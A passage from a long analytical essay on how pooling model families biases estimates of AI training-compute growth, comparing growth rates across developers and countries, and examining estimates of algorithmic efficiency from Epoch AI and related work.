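But pooling did little harm to the slope in the larger data set. For 2010 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimate 0.7 OOM a year both for all models and for regular models alone. For 2016 to 2022, they estimate 0.5 for all models, 0.6 for regular models and 0.3 for large ones. Both groups had models throughout this later period, so their average dates were probably close and the between-family weight was probably small. The difference in level between the groups increased the scatter around the pooled line, which explains 33%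 of the variation, compared with 48% for the regular models and 66% for the large ones.

The two groups are also less clear-cut than A and B. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a threshold that reproduced the selection, and they say they aren't confident in the distinction. The 95% intervals for growth from 2016 to 2022 are 0.1 to 0.5 OOM a year for the large-scale models and 0.5 to 0.8 for the others, and they warn that the apparent slowness of the large-scale models may be noise.

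### Why giving each family its own level may not be enough

The common-slope model removes the between-family part, but its estimate of 0.57 in the example is still below 0.70, the plain average of the two families' slopes (0.5 for A and 0.9 for B), because it gives A a weight of 10/12 and B a weight of 2/12. A has five times B's weight with fewer than twice as many models because its models span four years instead of two.

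Pesaran and Yang (2023), in *Estimation of Average Effects in Short T Heterogeneous Panels*, derive the conditions under which unequal weights bias the common slope. If the families' rates are unrelated to how much their dates vary, the common slope may still differ from the average rate by chance, but the difference shrinks as the number of families grows. If they are related, the bias remains however many families there are. Economists face the same problem when they estimate the returns to education, because people who expect to gain more from schooling may choose more of it.

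A concern with pooling AI developers is that newcomers grow faster than established ones because they are catching up. Newcomers also have short records, so the fastest families get the least weight in the common slope, which then underestimates the average rate.

The simple remedy is to fit each family separately and take the plain average of the rates, which economists call the mean group estimator. It gives 0.70 in the example. Pesaran and Yang show that it remains reliable when rates and weights are related, but it can be very unstable with short records. A family with two models released a month apart can have almost any estimated rate, and one extreme estimate can dominate the average. Their version therefore shrinks the estimates from units whose explanatory variable barely varies. They also propose a test that compares the two kinds of average, because a large gap suggests bias. The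 test needs many units, so it will have little power with a handful of developers.

Fitting each family separately removes the bias but gives noisier estimates. *Validating Approximate Slope Homogeneity in Large Panels* compares one pooled slope estimate with separate ones in a simulation of 50 units with 20 observations each. The squared error of the pooled estimate is roughly equal to the variance of the true slopes, while the squared error of the separate estimates stays the same however much the slopes differ. In this simulation, pooling is therefore more accurate for the individual units when the variance of the true slopes is below about 0.09.

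The same trade-off applies to A and B if the models scatter around their family's line with a standard deviation of, say, 0.5 OOM. As an estimate of B's rate, the common slope has a bias of −0.33 OOM a year and a standard error of 0.14, for a typical error of 0.36. A separate fit to B's three models has no bias but a standard error of 0.35. For A, the typical error is about 0.16 with either method. Even though B's yearly growth factor is more than twice A's, the data would be too noisy for separate fits to be much more accurate.

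### When pooling is harmless, and which forecasts still fail

Now suppose B had existed from the start, on the same trend, with models at 21.2 in year 0, 22.1 in year 1 and so on up to 24.8 in year 4. Both families then have the same release dates, and so the same average date, which makes the between-family weight zero. Both also have an S_f of 10, so the pooled slope is the plain average of their rates, 0.70 OOM a year. The pooled level is an average too, so the forecast for year 6 is 26.8, halfway between A's 27.0 and B's 26.6.

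This is roughly true even when the dates don't match exactly. Equal average dates are enough to remove the between-family part, and similar spreads keep the weights similar. An analyst can get closer to this case by using only the years in which all the families have models. In the original example, those are years 2 to 4. The pooled slope is again 0.70, but two of the eight models are left out.

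Matching dates prevent bias only in the forecast of the average logarithm, and forecasts for individual families are still biased. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026), which covers policies that groups adopt at different times, gives the bias of a pooled estimate for one group as the weighted average of the groups' values minus that group's own value. This bias can be zero for one group by coincidence, but it is zero for every group only if all their values are equal. For family A the bias is 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 OOM a year, and for B it is −0.2.

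Forecasts of the leader and of the total fail as well, even if the pooled slope is the exact average. Suppose two families start with equal compute and grow 3x and 7x a year. The average of their rates in logarithms corresponds to their geometric mean, √21 or 4.6x. Five years of growth gives:

| | Growth over five years |
|---|---|
| Slower family | 243x |
| Geometric mean rate, 4.6x a year | about 2,020x |
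| Mean of the two families | 8,525x |
| Faster family | 16,807x |

The pooled forecast is about 8 times too high for the slower family and 8 times too low for the leader. It is about 4 times too low for the mean of the two families, and therefore for their total. Using the ordinary average of the growth factors, 5x a year, still gives too low a forecast for the mean, at 3,125x.

### Why totals and frontiers bend upward

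The earlier example of two developers growing 3x and 10x a year, whose total curves upward on a log scale, is a case of a general result. Let F be the total over families that each grow exponentially, so that F = sum of a_f × exp(r_f × t), where a_f is a family's starting compute and r_f its growth rate in natural logarithms. The growth rate of the total is the average of the r_f, weighted by each family's share of the total at that time. A family that grows faster than the total gains share, so the average shifts toward the faster families. Working out the derivative gives

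yearly change in the total's growth rate = variance of the families' growth rates,

with the same weights. A variance is never negative, so on a log scale the total is a straight line if all the rates are equal and otherwise bends upward.

The result also applies to power laws, with log size in place of time. Canale (2026) proves it as Proposition 3 of *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a paper about whether the effort needed to make AI models safe grows faster or slower than the models themselves. The proof also shows that if the curve bends upward, a fitted line under-predicts everywhere beyond the data. A least-squares slope is a weighted average of the curve's local slopes within the data, so it can't exceed the slope at the last data point, and every later slope is at least as steep. The line also can't lie above the curve at the last data point, because a line fitted to an upward-bending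 curve passes below it at both ends and above it in the middle. From then on, the curve rises faster than the line.

A good fit to past totals is weak evidence that the trend will continue, because the forecast error can be large even when the data show no visible bend. In the original example, B accounts for only 6% of the two families' total compute in year 4. A line fitted to the yearly totals from years 0 to 4 has a slope of 0.51 OOM per year and comes within 0.01 OOM of every point. Its forecast is 1.3 times too low in year 6 and 15 times too low in year 10, when B accounts for most of the total.

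If the frontier is the largest model at each date, its trend also bends upward, because it follows whichever family's line is highest. In years 0 to 4 every frontier model belongs to A, so the fitted frontier trend is the same as A's, at 0.5 OOM a year. The forecast for year 10 is 29.0, but the true value is 30.2, which is 1.2 OOM or about 16 times higher. The frontier data contain no information about B until B takes the lead, so the only way to foresee the change is to track families behind the frontier.

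A family missing from the data makes the error worse if it grows quickly. Canale illustrates this with a simulation, using invented numbers, in which four kinds of safety failure increase with model size at different rates and the fastest-growing kind is never detected. A power law fitted to the detected failures of small models has an exponent 0.39 below the one that total failures eventually follow. The undetected kind accounts for 0.15 of this gap, and the upward bend in the pooled trend accounts for the other 0.24. For a model about 300 times larger than the largest one in the fit, the simulated number of failures is 4.6 times the forecast. For training compute, the equivalent would be a developer whose compute grows quickly but who doesn't disclose enough for anyone to estimate it.

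### When families slow down

The upward bend depends on each family keeping its own growth rate, which may not happen. A developer that grows quickly because it is catching up may slow as it nears the frontier, and all developers may run into limits on money, chips or power. Canale notes that fits to small models can instead over-predict when some categories saturate or vanish at large sizes.

A formula from demography shows how the two effects combine. Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002), in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, show that

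change in the total's growth rate = average change in the groups' growth rates + variance of those rates.

Both terms weight each group by its size. The first term is negative if the groups are slowing down, and the total bends downward if that term outweighs the variance.

World population went through exactly this change of sign around 1980. The table shows the yearly changes in its growth rate, in parts per 10,000:

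| | Around January 1979 | Around January 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Average change within countries | −0.459 | −1.545 |
| Variance between countries | +0.787 | +0.829 |
| Change in world growth rate | +0.328 | −0.716 |

In the late 1970s, growth was already slowing within countries on average, but the world's growth rate was still rising because fast-growing countries made up a growing share of the total. Three years later, the variance in growth rates across countries was almost the same, but the slowdown within countries had become strong enough to outweigh the effect of that shift. A forecaster who saw only the world total in 1979 would have missed the slowdown within countries.

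For A and B, the variance term is small while one family dominates. In year 4, it adds 0.02 OOM per year to the total's growth rate each year. If both families' growth rates were falling faster than that, the total's growth rate would already be falling too. The variance term peaks at about 0.09 in year 7, when the two families are equal in size.

A larger slowdown reverses the error. Suppose both families' growth rates halve after year 4, to 0.25 and 0.45 OOM a year. Both families then reach 27.5 in year 10, and their total is 27.8. The line fitted to the total in years 0 to 4 gives 29.1, which is about 18 times too high. The pooled line through the eight individual models gives 27.2, which is now only 4 times too low because its bias happens to offset part of the slowdown, which a forecaster couldn't count on.

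Canale recommends reporting the local slopes between neighbouring sizes alongside the overall fit. For compute, the equivalent is growth over successive periods. Rising local slopes are consistent with a mixture of families growing at different rates, and falling ones suggest that growth is slowing within families. But the 1979 figures show that total growth can speed up even while growth within the families slows, so the check is more informative when the analyst also applies it to each family.

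### Which way the forecast errs

The direction of the bias depends on the target and the data. The table below shows the errors of the pooled forecast for year 10 in three versions of the example. In all three, A grows at a constant 0.5 OOM a year and B at 0.9. In the first, both families have models in years 0 to 4. In the other two, B enters in year 2, below A in one and far above it in the other. If growth slowed enough after year 4, any forecast marked "too low" would instead be too high.

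| Target of the forecast | Same dates for A and B | B enters late and low (23.0) | B enters late and high (27.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two families, in logarithms | No bias | Too low, 260x | Too high, 46x |
| A, the slower family | Too high, 4x | Too low, 64x | Too high, 33,000x |
| B, the faster family | Too low, 4x | Too low, 1,000x | Too low, 15x |
| The leader in year 10 (B) | Too low, 4x | Too low, 1,000x | Too low, 15x |
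| Total of the two families | Too low, 4x | Too low, 1,100x | Too low, 15x |

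## Do developers and countries scale training compute at different rates?

The pooled estimate has barely changed since 2024. In its dashboard of 5 November 2026, Epoch AI still estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and elsewhere on its site it gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The interval reflects uncertainty about the slope of a single line through the five largest models at each date, so individual developers' rates could vary much more.

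The estimate may also be older than the dashboard's date. The trend has risen about 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at 5x a year, so the data probably end around late 2025 or early 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. More recent evidence about individual developers comes mainly from their spending and chips.

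A developer's growth rate also has to be compared with the rate for a suitable group of models. Epoch AI's 2024 report estimated that training compute grew 4.1x a year for all notable models since 2010 (Epoch AI later estimated 4.4x) but 9.5x a year for notable language models since June 2017, partly because language models were catching up with the rest of the field. A company that switched from image models to language models in those years could therefore appear to scale unusually fast without doing anything different from its competitors.

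### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta up to 2024

The 2024 report is still the best evidence on final training runs by developer. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute for each company's largest models. It then bootstrapped an interval by refitting the line to many random resamples of the same models. The standard errors in the last column are calculated from those intervals.

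| Developer | First model in the fit | Growth a year | Published interval | s (OOM a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x | 0.19 |
| Google DeepMind | July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x | 0.06 |
| Meta AI | July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x | 0.10 |

The report describes Meta's interval as 90% in the text but 80% in the summary table. The standard errors above assume that all three are 90% intervals.

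With these figures, the weighted average of the three rates is 0.74 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or 5.4x. Meta contributes 1.39 to Cochran's Q, Google DeepMind 0.53 and OpenAI almost nothing, for a total of 1.9. If the true rates were equal, Q would be at least this large about 38% of the time. If Meta's interval is really an 80% interval, its standard error rises to 0.13 and Q falls to 1.3. Either way, noise alone could explain the differences.

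But the data are also compatible with large differences. If tau, the spread of the true rates, were 0.36 OOM a year, there would still be a 5% chance of three estimates as close together as these. With that tau and an average of 5x a year, 90% of developers would fall between 1.3x and 20x a year. The comparison between Meta and Google DeepMind is more precise, but the 90% interval for the ratio of Meta's growth factor to Google DeepMind's still runs from 0.9 to 2.3. At the central estimates, Meta's training compute would triple relative to Google DeepMind's in three years.

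Partial pooling changes the three estimates by different amounts:

| tau (OOM a year) | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (common slope) | 5.4x | 5.4x | 5.4x |
| 0.1 | 5.6x | 5.1x | 6.3x |
| 0.3 | 5.4x | 4.9x | 7.0x |
| Separate fits | 5.3x | 4.9x | 7.1x |

OpenAI's rate hardly moves because it is already close to the average, even though it is the least certain of the three. Meta's is the only one for which the choice of tau matters much. (The faster growth of OpenAI's flagship GPT models, discussed earlier, comes from a narrower selection of its models.)

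The shape of the fitted trend affects the estimated growth rate as much as the choice of developer does. When Epoch AI let Google DeepMind's growth rate change once, the best fit had a break in January 2018 and growth of 3.5x a year afterwards. When it also allowed a sudden jump at the break, the later rate was 5.2x a year. The second estimate is 1.5 times the first, about the same as the ratio between Meta's and Google DeepMind's rates in the table.

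The three records also start in different years. Google DeepMind's starts in 2012, so it includes six years before the slowdown that Epoch AI found among frontier models around 2018, while OpenAI's includes less than one. If all developers slowed down together, a longer record would by itself give a company a higher average rate. Fitting all three companies from August 2017 would be fairer, but it would widen the intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta.

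Epoch AI treated Google DeepMind as one developer, combining models from Google Brain, DeepMind and Google Research, including those from before Google Brain and DeepMind merged in April 2023. It left out Anthropic because the company was newer and had released too few models. A hierarchical model could have included Anthropic, but Anthropic's estimated growth rate would have stayed close to the average of the other three developers.

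### China and the rest of the world

The difference between countries looks larger. Using data up to 7 January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading language models had grown 2.9x a year in China since late 2021, compared with 4.8x elsewhere.

To select the models, Epoch AI first removed the two AlphaGo outliers and models that were separately fine-tuned versions of others. It then took the running top ten by training compute in each group, and from those kept only the language and multimodal models released since 2018. Filtering in this order leaves out early language models that were still far smaller than other AI systems and would have made growth look faster. The final data set had 49 models developed in China and 60 elsewhere.

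Epoch AI then fitted three types of trend to each group: a straight line, a line with one change of slope, and a line with one change of slope and a jump. It tried a breakpoint at every month that left at least ten models in each segment, and rejected downward jumps as implausible for a frontier. It chose the type of trend with the lowest BIC, but when the BICs differed by less than 2 points, it chose the one with the lower cross-validation error. If those errors were within 5% of each other, it chose the simplest trend.

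This procedure selected a change of slope in October 2021 for China and a straight line for the other countries.Selecting by lowest BIC alone would have given a jump in April 2021 for China, followed by growth of 3.5x a year, and a change of slope in December 2019 for the others, followed by growth of 4.3x a year. The table shows how much the gap would widen if each pair of rates continued for four years. It also includes the rates Epoch AI found when it followed only the largest model in each group.

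| Version of the comparison | China | Elsewhere | Widening of the gap in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's chosen trends | 2.9x | 4.8x | 7.5x |
| Trends with the lowest BIC | 3.5x | 4.3x | 2.3x |
| Largest model only | 3.1x | 4.2x | 3.4x |

China's growth is slower in all three versions, which supports the conclusion that it is scaling compute more slowly. But the versions use largely the same data, so they aren't independent confirmations. The size of the difference is much less certain because it depends on a choice between trends that fit about equally well.

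The starting gap also depends on the fit. According to Epoch AI, China would need about two years at 2.9x a year, or 1.5 years at 3.5x a year, to reach where the other countries' trend stood at the time of the analysis. This implies a gap of about 8x or 6.5x in early 2025. Four years later, the gap would be about 63x with the chosen trends and 15x with the lowest-BIC trends. Under a common-slope model, the gap would not change.

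The two trends also cover different periods. China's rate applies only after October 2021, while the rate for other countries comes from a line that starts in 2018. When Epoch AI allowed segments with as few as five models, the preferred trend for the other countries changed slope in late 2019 and then grew 4.4x a year, so some of the difference between 2.9x and 4.8x may reflect the earlier start. Fitting both groups over the same years and directly testing the difference in slopes would remove this problem.

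Coverage may be worse for Chinese models because Epoch AI's team finds them harder to discover, though the team thinks the problem is limited at the frontier. The estimate of China's growth is too low if the missing models are mostly recent large ones, and too high if they are mostly early large ones.

More recent evidence from China is more about how much compute it has than how fast that compute is growing. In November 2026, a report listed in Epoch AI's *Publications* estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. This is a gap of about 14x between two sites at one date, and without an earlier measurement we can't tell whether it is widening.

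### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Data on developers' spending are more recent. The growth rates mentioned at the start, 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI, come from a November 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The next table adds the cloud spending for 2024 and 2025 reported in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

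| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | – |
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| 2026 | almost $40 billion (third quarter, annualised) | $50 billion (planned for the year) |

Anthropic's spending grew 5.8x in 2024 and 2.7x in 2025. From mid-2025 to the third quarter of 2026, it grew at about 4.8x a year. These rates are approximate because the figures for 2023 and 2026 include infrastructure, while the others are for cloud compute. OpenAI's spending grew 2.4x in 2025, and its plan for 2026 implies about 3x. The two companies' spending therefore grew at similar rates in 2025, the only full year that can be compared directly using the table.

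The year-to-year variation makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic's underlying growth is faster. If the three steps are independent draws around a steady rate, as in a random walk, their average has a standard error of about 0.10 OOM a year. The difference between 4x and 3x growth is 0.12 OOM a year, so it could easily be due to chance, although three steps give only a rough standard error. If the difference persisted, Anthropic's spending would rise 2.4-fold relative to OpenAI's in three years.

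Shorter periods can give more extreme growth rates. Anthropic reportedly spent around $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026. The rise to almost $10 billion two quarters later corresponds to growth of about 11x a year. A trend fitted only to those quarters would make Anthropic look like a large outlier, although its growth since 2023 has averaged about 4x a year.

Spending growth also understates compute growth because AI chips' performance per dollar has improved 1.49x a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If both companies benefit equally, spending growth of 4x and 3x corresponds to compute growth of about 6x and 4.5x. They may not, since OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia chips, while Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs.

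### How much computing capacity each developer has

Epoch AI also estimates the total computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and serving users. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100. Brackets show the 90% interval for each estimate. The growth factors are calculated from the central estimates.

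| Developer | End of 2024 (thousands) | End of 2025 (thousands) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 209 (145–298) | 1,190 (842–1,720) | 5.7x |
| OpenAI | 384 (276–485) | 1,740 (1,250–2,190) | 4.5x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 (124–480) | 996 (606–1,640) | 4.0x |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214–775) | 1,580 (1,010–2,550) | 3.8x |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203 (171–237) | 635 (587–787) | 3.1x |

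Growth ranges from 3.1x to 5.7x, but the intervals are wide. Assuming the errors in the two years are independent, Q is 4.3 and the estimate of tau is only 0.03 OOM. The expected Q would be 4 if the growth rates were equal.

Each developer's errors in the two years are probably correlated rather than independent, because a mistake about DeepMind's share of Google's chips, for example, would affect both years in the same direction. Such errors would partly cancel when comparing the years. With a correlation of 0.5, Q doubles to about 8.5, still below the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5% level. Even a significant result would show only that growth differed between developers in 2025, since one year of growth isn't enough to tell whether a developer is persistently faster.

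The ranking also depends on how Epoch AI made the estimates. For the end of 2024, it divided Anthropic's spending, at an annual rate of $3.58 billion, by the yearly cost of one H100-equivalent at an assumed price of $1.95 an hour. For the end of 2025, it multiplied about 1.4 gigawatts of power, a figure from an OpenAI memo to investors, by the computing capacity per megawatt. Anthropic's 5.7x growth is therefore calculated from estimates made with two different methods, and the second relies on a rival's estimate.

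OpenAI's figures show how much this could matter. The company disclosed its data centres' power capacity for both dates, and Epoch AI converted it to computing capacity using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. Epoch AI also tried the spending method, which gave 506,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2024 and 1.64 million for the end of 2025. This change of method reduces growth from 4.5x to 3.2x, which moves OpenAI from second place to almost level with SpaceXAI.

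### Final training runs can shrink while a company grows

OpenAI's total computing capacity grew quickly in 2025, but its flagship model's training run probably didn't. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. The measures for the same company in 2024 and 2025 are far apart:

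| Measure for OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute for research and development | about $5 billion | about $9 billion (projected) | 1.8x |
| Spending on all cloud compute | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 2.4x |
| Power capacity at year-end | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW | 3.2x |
| Computing capacity at year-end | 384,000 H100-equivalents | 1.74 million | 4.5x |
| Final training run, GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | – | – | below 1x |

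When growth is concentrated late in the year, part of the difference arises because spending covers the whole year but capacity is measured at year-end. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so computing capacity grew faster than power capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17x over 2024 and 2025 combined, while its power capacity grew about 9.5x.

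GPT-5's training run was smaller because OpenAI changed how it used its compute. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, as for post-training, which refines its behaviour. Around September 2024, new post-training methods for reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model because making them work at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more experiments and data than it had time for. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

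Extrapolating the GPT series would have missed this change. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training to stay on that trend.

Leading models from developers other than OpenAI also fell behind the compute trend. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than 3x its training compute, while growth of 5x a year would have meant a 56-fold increase. According to Epoch AI, training compute for the most compute-intensive models kept growing at about that pace, but those models weren't always the best performers. A developer's growth rate can therefore look slower when the analyst tracks its most capable models instead of the ones trained with the most compute.

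Final runs are also a small and variable part of total research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that published financial details when they went public. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure is uncertain because it includes a video model, Hailuo 02, whose estimated cost spans a wide range. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, but this is a lower bound because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments.

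These shares are large enough to alter growth rates. Suppose a company spends 1.8x as much on research compute as the year before, and each dollar buys 1.49x as much computation. Its research compute then grows 2.7x. If the largest training run's share of that compute falls from 10% to 3%, the run shrinks by about 20%. If the share instead rises to 20%, the run grows 5.4x. Spending data therefore help estimate how fast a company could scale its largest run, but they can't replace estimates of the run itself.

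### Filling in compute that developers don't disclose

When a model's training compute is undisclosed, an analyst can leave the model out or impute the compute, meaning fill it in with an estimate. Leaving models out can bias a comparison if some developers disclose more than others. For example, closed developers' records may stop in early 2025 while open developers' records continue, so a change affecting the whole industry would look like a difference between companies. Imputation can make developers look more alike than they are.

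Estimates based on benchmark scores can hide differences in how fast developers scale training compute. Suppose a typical developer's training compute grows 5x a year and its algorithmic efficiency 3x, so its effective compute grows 15x. A competitor's training compute grows only 3x a year, but its efficiency grows 5x. Its effective compute also grows 15x, so its benchmark scores keep pace. An analyst who assumes that efficiency grows 3x a year for every developer will conclude that the competitor's training compute grew 5x, and will miss the differences in both compute and efficiency growth.

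For the country comparison, Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It considered these estimates more speculative than most of its data but included them because the models were important. Adding them didn't noticeably change the results, so they are unlikely to explain the difference between 2.9x and 4.8x.

Filling gaps from the general trend pulls fitted rates together more directly. Suppose a developer releases one model a year for five years and its training compute grows 2x (0.30 OOM) a year, but it discloses compute for only the first three models. If the analyst extends its record from the third model at the industry's 5x (0.70 OOM) a year, the fitted rate for all five models is 3.2x (0.50 OOM) a year, halfway to the industry's rate in OOM. Applying the shrinkage rule then moves the estimate toward the average a second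 time. The imputed points also lie exactly on a line, so treating them as real data makes the standard error too small and the shrinkage too weak for a developer with so little disclosed data.

Epoch AI estimated capacity for Google DeepMind and Meta by multiplying the number of chips running at each parent company by the share it thought the AI lab used, so each lab's estimated growth partly reflects its parent's growth. For DeepMind, the central share was 44% in 2024 and 46% in 2025. Google's total running capacity grew 3.6x, which accounts for nearly all of DeepMind's estimated growth of 3.8x. Epoch AI had little direct evidence for the 2024 share. It extrapolated the 2025 range backward and widened it to 25–75%, calling this "a fairly unprincipled guess". If DeepMind's share had doubled from 23% to 46%, its capacity would have grown about 7x.

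To include this uncertainty in the growth rates, the analyst can use simulation, drawing each unknown value many times from its plausible range, refitting the trend each time, and adding the variation between fits to the standard error. Errors that affect several models should be drawn together. Denain and Wu, for example, use one chip price for all models in each simulation, because prices depend mostly on the market. An error that multiplies all of a developer's compute estimates by the same factor changes the developer's estimated level of compute but not its growth rate. If the error grows over time, as when the analyst is wrong about how fast efficiency improves, it also changes the growth rate, and drawing values independently for each model would largely average this effect away.

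## How does pooling change estimates of algorithmic efficiency?

Analysts infer algorithmic efficiency from models' performance and training compute, so they have to decide how much of the improvement in performance to credit to compute and how much to better methods. Pooling model families affects this split and the rate of algorithmic progress estimated from it.

Early estimates came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented 15 open-source image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) put this pace at a halving of the compute needed every 16 months from 2012 to 2020, or a 1.7x efficiency gain a year. They themselves fitted the accuracy of many classifiers at once to compute, data and publication year, and estimated a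 halving every nine months, or 2.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months (8x to 1.4x a year).

One reason for the difference is that Hernandez and Brown measured progress at a single level of performance. When Erdil and Besiroglu varied that level, the halving time was 7.7 months for 60% accuracy (2.9x a year), 5.4 months for 84% (4.7x) and 0.67 months for 88% (about 250,000x). The last rate is so high because early methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach 88%. Fitting all levels together avoids having to choose one, but it assumes a constant rate of progress. Erdil and Besiroglu made that assumption because they had too few models to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warn that their result isn't evidence that progress was constant.

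*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compares 231 models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted the next word in up to three text collections. It estimates that the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.4).

Another choice was whether to fit one rate of progress for all three text collections or a separate rate for each. The table shows the average squared error in cross-validation, with one model left out at a time. Each figure is the lowest error across several strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted parameters small.

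| What each text collection has of its own | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one level, one rate) | 0.0523 |
| Its own level | 0.0486 |
| Its own level and its own rate | 0.0485 |
| Its own level, with no algorithmic progress | 0.0631 |

Separate levels clearly helped, but adding separate rates made little difference. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues chose the single rate because it was easier to interpret and predicted almost as well with fewer parameters (they count two fewer, though their equations seem to imply four). The 0.0001 difference in error is too small to favour either version, since changing only the regularisation moved the single-rate model's error by up to 0.002, about twenty times as much.

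Pooling was attractive because fitting part of the data separately could give an imprecise estimate. A fit to only the non-Transformer models gave an estimated halving time of 8.8 months, close to the main result, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time would mean that algorithms were getting worse.

### The Rosetta Stone estimate

In the more recent *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues use the equation introduced earlier, C = k log F + b, to estimate the yearly growth in efficiency in two steps.

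The first step is to estimate k, the return to compute, within model families that share a training recipe. The estimates are 0.18 for Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168.

They then use this k to calculate b for every other model with a compute estimate, as b = C − 0.168 × log F. Among models that weren't distilled and that set a new best capability at release, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

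exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

This estimate is more than twice the 2024 estimate for language models, but the difference doesn't show that progress sped up. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training and next-word prediction, whereas the Rosetta Stone capability scale combines many benchmarks and so also reflects improvements in post-training. The main Rosetta Stone analysis also uses only data from 2023 onward.

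Repeating the second step with each family's own k gives very different answers:

| Family that supplies k | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency growth a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x (2x to 10x) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x (1x to 10x) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x (7x to 50x) |

The overall range of 1x to 50x runs from the lowest end of these intervals to the highest. All three rows describe the same frontier models and differ only in the value of k used to interpret them, so the intervals aren't the rates at which the three Llama families improved.

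Llama 3.1 accounts for much of the spread. Ho and colleagues don't know why its k is so low. They suspected distillation, but as far as they know, Meta didn't distil the smaller Llama 3.1 models. They trust this family's result less than the others but saw no strong reason to exclude it. Adding distilled models to the data gave them a fourth family, Qwen 2.5, with a k of 0.15. This lowered the average k slightly to 0.1625 and gave a central estimate of about 5x a year, but did little to resolve the uncertainty.

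### Why a small error in k becomes a large error in the rate

The family table shows that k affects the result twice. With a lower k, less of the capability gain is attributed to compute, so the rise in b is larger. That rise is then divided by k, so a lower k increases the result again.

Let c be the yearly gain in capability among the frontier models and f the yearly growth in their log compute. The rise in b is what remains after subtracting compute's contribution, c − k × f. Dividing by k gives

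log of yearly efficiency growth = c / k − f.

Frontier compute grows about 5x a year, so f is 1.61. The main estimate then implies a c of 0.297 + 0.168 × 1.61, or 0.57. This is close to the 0.55 a year that Ho and colleagues measure directly for frontier capability, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. With c fixed at 0.57 and f at 1.61, the formula gives these rates:

| k | Efficiency growth a year | Over three years |
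|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23x | 12,000x |
| 0.15 | 8.9x | 700x |
| 0.168 | 6.0x | 210x |
| 0.20 | 3.5x | 41x |
| 0.22 | 2.7x | 19x |

If k is 10% too low, the estimated yearly rate is 8.7x instead of 6.0x. An error of this size is easy to make with three families, because the standard error of their average k, calculated from the spread of the three values, is about 0.024, or 14%. Changing k by one standard error either way gives rates from roughly 4x to 10x a year.

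Dropping a family has a similar effect. The same formula gives a rate of about 4x a year without Llama 3.1, 7x without the original Llama and 9x without Llama 2.

### What happens when all models supply k

Ho and colleagues also estimated k from every model with a compute estimate, regardless of its recipe. This much larger dataset gives a k of 0.22, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.24. The estimated rate falls to 2.7x a year for the same kind of frontier as in the main analysis.

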